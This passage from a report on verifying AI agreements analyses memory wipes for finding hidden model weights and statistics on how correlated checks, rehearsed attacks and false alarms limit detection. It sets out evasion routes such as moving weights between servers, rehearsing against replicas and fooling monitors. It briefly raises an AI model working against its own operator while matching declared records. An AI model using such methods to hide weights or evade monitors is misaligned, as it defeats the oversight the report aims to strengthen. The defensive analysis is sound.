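The drives are now the main obstacle. The manufacturer advertised a writing speed of 4,000 MB per second for the test drive, but the drive slowed to between 70 and 180 MB per second after writing about 12 GB. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of a server's time if it lasted 43 minutes and 14% if it lasted 24 hours. The engineers plan to try writing to several drives in parallel and to study data centers that keep the drives outside the wiped servers.

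A wipe also can't erase the software that performs it. samdorey expects this to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on each system. But if 1 GiB remained on every server, about 755 servers together could hold the 810 GB of weights of a 405-billion-parameter model. Network switches also have memory, and the engineers haven't yet worked out how to wipe it.

### Why all the servers must be full at once

Suppose a prover has 20 servers and its hidden model would fill one of them. If the verifier wipes them one after another, the prover can copy the model to a server that is not being wiped, then move it again before that server is wiped. All 20 wipes succeed, but the prover still has the model. samdorey gives the same reason for wiping all the drives and trays of a system together.

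The one-millisecond deadline does not solve this problem because, by Cankaya's figures, it is long enough to fetch a label from a neighboring server hundreds of times. If the verifier fills all 20 servers together, fetching no longer helps. The prover can still move labels between servers, but the labels take up all the available memory and leave no space for the hidden model.

This works only if each server receives a different seed. With a shared seed, one full server could answer for all 20. The verifier must also prevent the servers from using storage elsewhere. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a server could still meet the deadline with help from a site up to about 100 kilometers away. The verifier can disconnect the outside cables during the wipe or monitor them with network taps.

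Several data centers can take part in the same wipe. They can fill their memory at different speeds, but each must keep it full until the slowest has finished and all have answered their challenges. If the verifier released one site 20 seconds early, someone could have time to copy a one-terabyte model into it. samdorey reports no test that wiped even two servers together, so coordinating thousands remains untested.

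When the verifier wipes the 20 servers one at a time, it can check every label on every server and still miss the hidden model, because the prover can move the model to a server that isn't being wiped. When all 20 are full at once, the prover can keep the model only by discarding a twentieth of the labels, wherever it stores the model. If the prover cannot recalculate those labels in time, 59 random challenges spread across the servers have a 95% chance of finding a missing label.

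## Estimating detection when checks can fail together

The 59 memory challenges have a 95% chance of exposing the prover only if its hardware is too slow to recalculate the missing labels. If it secretly has faster hardware, it will pass every challenge, however many the verifier issues. A verifier can rarely rule out a method like this completely, but it can estimate the probability of one and include it in the calculation.

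### Adding the chance of a shared failure

Let w be the probability that the prover has a method that defeats every check. If it has one, it escapes. If not, the usual estimate applies, with a share s of the record forged and k random checks. The total chance of escape is

w + (1 − w)(1 − s)^k

Cankaya calculates that if 1% of items are flawed, 1,000 checks have a 99.996% chance of finding at least one, provided that every check of a flawed item finds the flaw. If there is a 5% chance that the prover can make every check miss, the chance of detection drops to 95%. The table gives the chance of detection for several values of w, with 1% of the record forged.

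| Checks | w = 0 | w = 1% | w = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.999% | 99.0% | 95.0% |

If a shared failure defeats every check with probability w, no number of checks can raise detection above 1 − w. With w at 5%, the shared failure accounts for more than half of the remaining risk after about 300 checks. After that, the verifier gains more by looking for ways the checks could be defeated than by running more of them.

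Readers can also use the formula to judge a claimed detection rate. A regime can detect 99.996% of cheaters only if w is below 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, so anyone who claims that rate should be able to explain why w is that low.

### When the catch rate is uncertain

A method of cheating may also defeat some checks and not others. Let q be the probability that one random check catches the prover. This depends on the prover's method, which the verifier doesn't know, but it is the same for every check. For any particular q, the checks are independent and the prover escapes with probability (1 − q)^k. The verifier has to average this over the possible values of q. With E standing for the average,

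E[(1 − q)^k] ≥ (1 − E[q])^k

so using the average catch rate in the usual formula can only make the regime look better than it is. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, which averages 10%. Ten checks then miss the prover 55% of the time, compared with 35% if q is certain to be 10%. The checks work very well in the good case, but that cannot make up for the bad case, in which they never work. For two checks, the gap between the two sides of the inequality is exactly the variance of q, a standard measure of how widely it varies.

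*IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes a way to audit language-model services, gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit method detects a dishonest response only 1% of the time. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, so about 3,000 audits catch it 95% of the time. This is correct if each dishonest response has an independent 1% chance of being detected. But a 1% average could also mean that the method always detects one kind of cheating in a hundred and never detects the others. In that case, 3,000 audits catch about 1% of providers who choose a kind at random, and none who know which kind to avoid.

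Statisticians often describe an uncertain proportion with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If q has mean m, and the results of any two checks have correlation ρ, the distribution's two parameters are

a = m(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ

and the chance of escaping k checks is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

With a mean of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 8.1. The last column of the table shows how many independent checks would give the same protection.

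| Checks | Escape if independent | Escape with correlation 0.1 | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 48.4% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 9.7% | 22 |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 1.3% | 41 |

Each extra check adds less to the overall chance of detection, because each miss makes it more likely that the prover has a method the checks are bad at catching. The first check has a 10% chance of catching the prover, but if the first hundred all miss, the next has only a 0.8% chance.

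A correlation this small is easy to overlook. Two independent checks would both miss cheating 81% of the time, while two checks with this correlation both miss it 81.9% of the time. A verifier who tested the checks in pairs would need thousands of trials to notice the difference, but over 100 checks the correlation raises the chance that cheating goes undetected more than 3,000-fold.

### Estimating w from attack trials

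The most direct evidence about w comes from people who try to defeat the whole regime. Suppose n teams make serious, independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had probability p of success, the probability of n failures would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

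Sixty failed attempts therefore support an upper limit of about 5% on w. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 failed attempts, and supporting the 99.996% figure would take about 75,000.

Software engineers have run tests on this scale. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a safety system must pass about 46,000 tests without a failure before engineers can be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 uses. Engineers completed such a test for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. A computer can run those tests automatically, but an attempt to defeat an inspection regime may take a skilled team months.

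*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) states the rule for independent trials, but attack attempts often aren't independent. A team that runs one unsuccessful method a thousand times has made only one attempt to find a method that works. Sixty teams that read the same papers and try the same ideas may amount to only a few independent attempts.

If an attack succeeds and the verifier repairs the weakness, the count should start again. Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating repaired software as a new program and counting only the tests it has passed since the repair, because a repair can introduce new faults.

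The upper limit is more cautious than a best guess. If a verifier starts out considering every value of w equally likely, its expected value for w after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which is 1.6% after 60. The verifier can use either figure in the formula, as long as it states which.

Both figures apply only to attackers like those in the trials, and a new kind of attacker can make such evidence obsolete. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme under review as a US standard. Human experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding such an attack, according to Paganini's *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (2026). A test of an inspection regime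 should therefore give the attackers the resources a state would have, including the best AI models, full knowledge of the rules and copies of the equipment.

### Combining different kinds of check

The verifier can add a second kind of check that fails for different reasons, instead of improving the first. Suppose the prover has a 5% chance of being able to falsify its chip logs and a 5% chance of being able to fool the network taps. If these are independent, the chance that it can do both is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same calculation for AI safety measures that each fail 1% of the time. Five of them would all fail at once in one case out of ten billion, but only if their failures are independent.

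A common cause of failure limits how low this figure can go. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the prover has recruited the guards who protect both the chips and the taps, and that each 5% includes this 2%. The chance that the prover can defeat both checks is then about 2.1%, more than eight times the product. Adding a third kind of check that the same guards protect lowers the chance to only 2.0%.

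Failures can also coincide without any shared part, simply because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this for programs written by separate teams. In their model, the chance that two programs both fail is

(average failure rate)² + variance of the difficulty

where the difficulty of an input is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which each program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplication predicts that both fail 0.0034% of the time, but the actual figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high, because the failures are concentrated on a few difficult inputs.

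Provers vary in the same way. Suppose that one prover in ten is very capable and has an independent 50% chance of defeating each kind of check, while the others can't defeat either. Each check then fails against 5% of provers, as before, but both fail against 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected from multiplying the two rates. The verifier should therefore calculate the risk separately for the most capable prover it expects to face.

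Experiments have confirmed that separately built systems tend to fail together. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems in which three versions voted were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, though some were less reliable than the best single versions.

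Using deliberately different methods can help more. If different cases are difficult for the two methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the difficulties rise and fall together. The covariance can be zero or negative. If it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than the product of their failure rates would predict.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks meant to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions fail together. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Improving one check did not always improve the combination. An extended set of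 rules missed a fifth fewer harmful actions than the original set, but caught nothing new when combined with three AI judges.

Yang's test cases did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and such an attacker would look for actions that both kinds of check miss. The results also concern agents, not training records. But verifiers can use the same method by trying every test attack against all their checks and counting how often all the checks miss it. They cannot work this out from the separate miss rates.

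### The weakest part of a regime

Adding another kind of check helps only if it covers the way the prover cheats. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts: confirming that declared work is described accurately, that it follows the rules, that declared data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared data centers. A prover has to get past only one of these and will choose the one least likely to catch it. If the four parts would catch a violation 99%, 95%, 95% and 60% of the time, the regime catches it about 60% of the time. If the weakest part is the search for hidden data centers, replaying declared training thousands more times would not raise that figure.

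Baker and colleagues add that this rule does not account for small violations spread over several parts. Suppose hiding a whole training run in one place carries a 60% risk of detection, while hiding half of it in each of two places carries a 40% risk for each half. If the two risks are independent, splitting the run raises the total risk to 64%. If the two sets of checks succeed and fail together, splitting lowers the total risk to 40%. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each part than for the whole, for example half as high.

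### Whether a hidden cheater is easier to stop

A regime may be able to deter cheating even if it cannot detect all of it. Cankaya applies a model by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, in which a "covert adversary" wants to cheat but also wants to stay hidden. It is deterred if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If cheating is worth $1 billion and getting caught costs $2 billion, any detection rate above 50% is enough to deter it, so it hardly matters whether the rate is 99.996% or 95%. Cankaya argues that this gives the verifier an advantage, because a hidden attacker loses everything the first time it fails and can't keep trying until something works, as an open attacker can. The verifier can also add layers until the risk to the attacker is too great. But the cost of getting caught is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of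 ways to verify AI agreements, does not specify what response to a violation would be enough to deter one.

Cankaya acknowledges that a prover's ability to rehearse attacks on replicas weakens this argument. The 5% in the earlier example describes the verifier's uncertainty, but the prover may know whether it has a working method. A prover that knows it has one faces almost no risk of detection, so no penalty will deter it.

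This also changes what the detection rate means. Suppose 5% of provers have a method that defeats every check and all of them use it, while only 10% of the others cheat. Out of 1,000 provers, 50 cheat with the method and 95 without it. Even if the checks catch all 95, they catch only 66% of the cheaters, although w is still 5%.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) gives a small example of how rehearsal can help an attacker. The experiment checked an AI system's declared answers by running the system again and measuring how much the new answers differed in meaning. An attacker that knew the rule and practiced against it was caught in 11 of 15 trials. In five of those 11, its own practice runs had clearly predicted failure. An attacker that skipped those five trials would have been caught in 6 of the remaining 10.

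Cankaya replies that the attacker must still get through every layer at once, every time it cheats. It has to make the monitors produce convincing false records, because the verifier would notice the missing data if it switched them off. If a method works 99% of the time and the prover has to use it 100 times, the method has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

The 3/n rule applies to the prover too. To keep its total risk below 5% over 1,000 uses, it needs a method that fails less than about once in 20,000 uses. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes around 60,000 rehearsals without a failure.

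The strength of this reply depends on why a method fails. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, a software fault that appears once will reappear whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. A prover who finds such a fault in a replica may therefore need only a few rehearsals, and having to beat every check adds little protection. Human guards and whistleblowers are much harder to rehearse against, because the prover cannot build copies of them. This suggests combining technical checks with human ones, and varying the equipment so that replicas do not match it exactly.

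Readers of Cankaya's draft raised further objections in its comments:

- The argument works only if an alarm means cheating. Cankaya proposes AI agents that examine records for forbidden uses, and two commenters expect these to raise many false alarms. One warns that a cheater could stay within the normal range of errors until the verifier learns to ignore them.
- The argument assumes an adversary that cares about getting caught. If the prover is honest but its AI model is working against it, the model may not be deterred, and its activity could match every declared record.
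- The prover seems to have a lot of control over how the sampling works, including how its work is grouped into items and how many faults it is allowed. The commenter suspects that a prover could exploit this but does not describe an attack.
- Requiring exactly repeatable computation could make monitored chips slow and expensive to use, which would push work onto unmonitored ones. Cankaya replied that running a finished model is usually repeatable already. The commenter accepted this but maintained that training is harder.

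The draft's answer to false alarms is the agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, but it does not specify one.

A related difficulty is convincing others that cheating took place. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in the basic covert-adversary model, the party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge. The paper's protocol produces a certificate that anyone can check and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper suggests that the threat of public exposure would make even a low detection rate a sufficient deterrent. A signed commitment could play a similar role for a training record by proving that the prover submitted the data that failed, though it would not prove that the failure was deliberate.

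### False alarms also accumulate

A cheater escapes only if every check misses, but one false alarm is enough to implicate an honest prover. As with unreadable segments, a 0.1% risk per check gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 independent checks.

An alarm is then weak evidence of cheating. Suppose one run in a hundred has 1% of its segments forged, and the verifier makes 1,000 checks on every run. It will flag nearly all the dishonest runs but also 63% of the honest ones, so fewer than 2% of flagged runs will be dishonest. The verifier would soon start dismissing alarms, as the commenter feared.

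If a single cause, such as a faulty software update, produces most false alarms, fewer honest runs have any than if the alarms were independent, but the affected runs have many at once. Many mismatches therefore don't prove cheating unless the verifier has ruled out a common fault.

One remedy is to reject a run only after several checks fail. The table shows the effect for 1,000 checks, assuming that each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm and that a forged segment always fails when checked.

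| The verifier rejects a run after | Honest runs rejected | Runs caught with 1% forged | Runs caught with 0.1% forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 63% | 99.998% | 86% |
| 4 failures | 1.9% | 99.5% | 14% |
| 5 failures | 0.4% | 98.5% | 5% |

Waiting for five failures is clearly worthwhile against a prover who forges 1% of the run. The verifier still catches 98.5% of such runs, and if one run in a hundred is dishonest, about 73% of rejected runs are now dishonest. But a prover who forges only one segment in a thousand can escape rejection by causing fewer than five failures.

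### Thresholds and follow-up checks

The verifier can also reduce false alarms by making each check more lenient. Keeping an honest run's total risk of a false alarm below 1% over 1,000 checks requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% per check. If that requires a wider tolerance, a forgery can also deviate further and still pass.

Nguyen and colleagues faced this choice with a statistical test they used alongside replay. The test measures how consistent the numbers in each gradient are, and they set its thresholds to reject at most 5% of honest runs. In the final evaluation, their full system rejected between 0% and 4.4% of them, depending on the type of network. If a prover flips the signs of a share s of the numbers, the measure falls to (1 − 2s)² of its normal value, which is 64% when 10% are flipped and 25% when 25% are flipped. A threshold at half the normal value would therefore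 catch a prover who flips more than about 15% but miss one who flips 10%, however many training steps the verifier examines.

Alimoğlu's experiment shows the same limit for repeated checks. With a fixed threshold that accepted nearly all honest answers, 26 of 29 deliberately false answers passed after one repeat and 27 passed after five. Repeating the check only measured the same distance more precisely, and that distance was within the threshold.

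Alimoğlu then tried a threshold based on how much the repeated answers differed. With five repeats, it caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. With three repeats, it also caught 19 but rejected three of the honest answers, because three repeats were too few to measure the normal variation reliably.

Follow-up checks can reduce false alarms without loosening the threshold. If a random fault in the verifier's equipment causes a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, repeating the check on another machine reduces the rate to one in a million. The chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 checks then falls from 63% to 0.1%. A segment that fails because it was forged will still fail the repeated check.

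Repeating the replay does not help if the fault occurred during the original training, because the wrong result is part of the record and every correct replay will differ from it. The verifier needs other evidence, such as the machine's error logs or the pattern of failures in other segments. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages. The verifier could first ask for an explanation, then run a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks, and finally require a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty.

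Each stage lets an honest prover clear itself, but it also lets a dishonest one try to explain away the evidence. If an investigation mistakes one real forgery in ten for a fault, and the mistakes are independent, a prover with 1% of its segments forged still has only about a 0.01% chance of escaping 1,000 checks. But a prover with an excuse that works every time will escape no matter how many forgeries the verifier finds, so the verifier should include that possibility in w.
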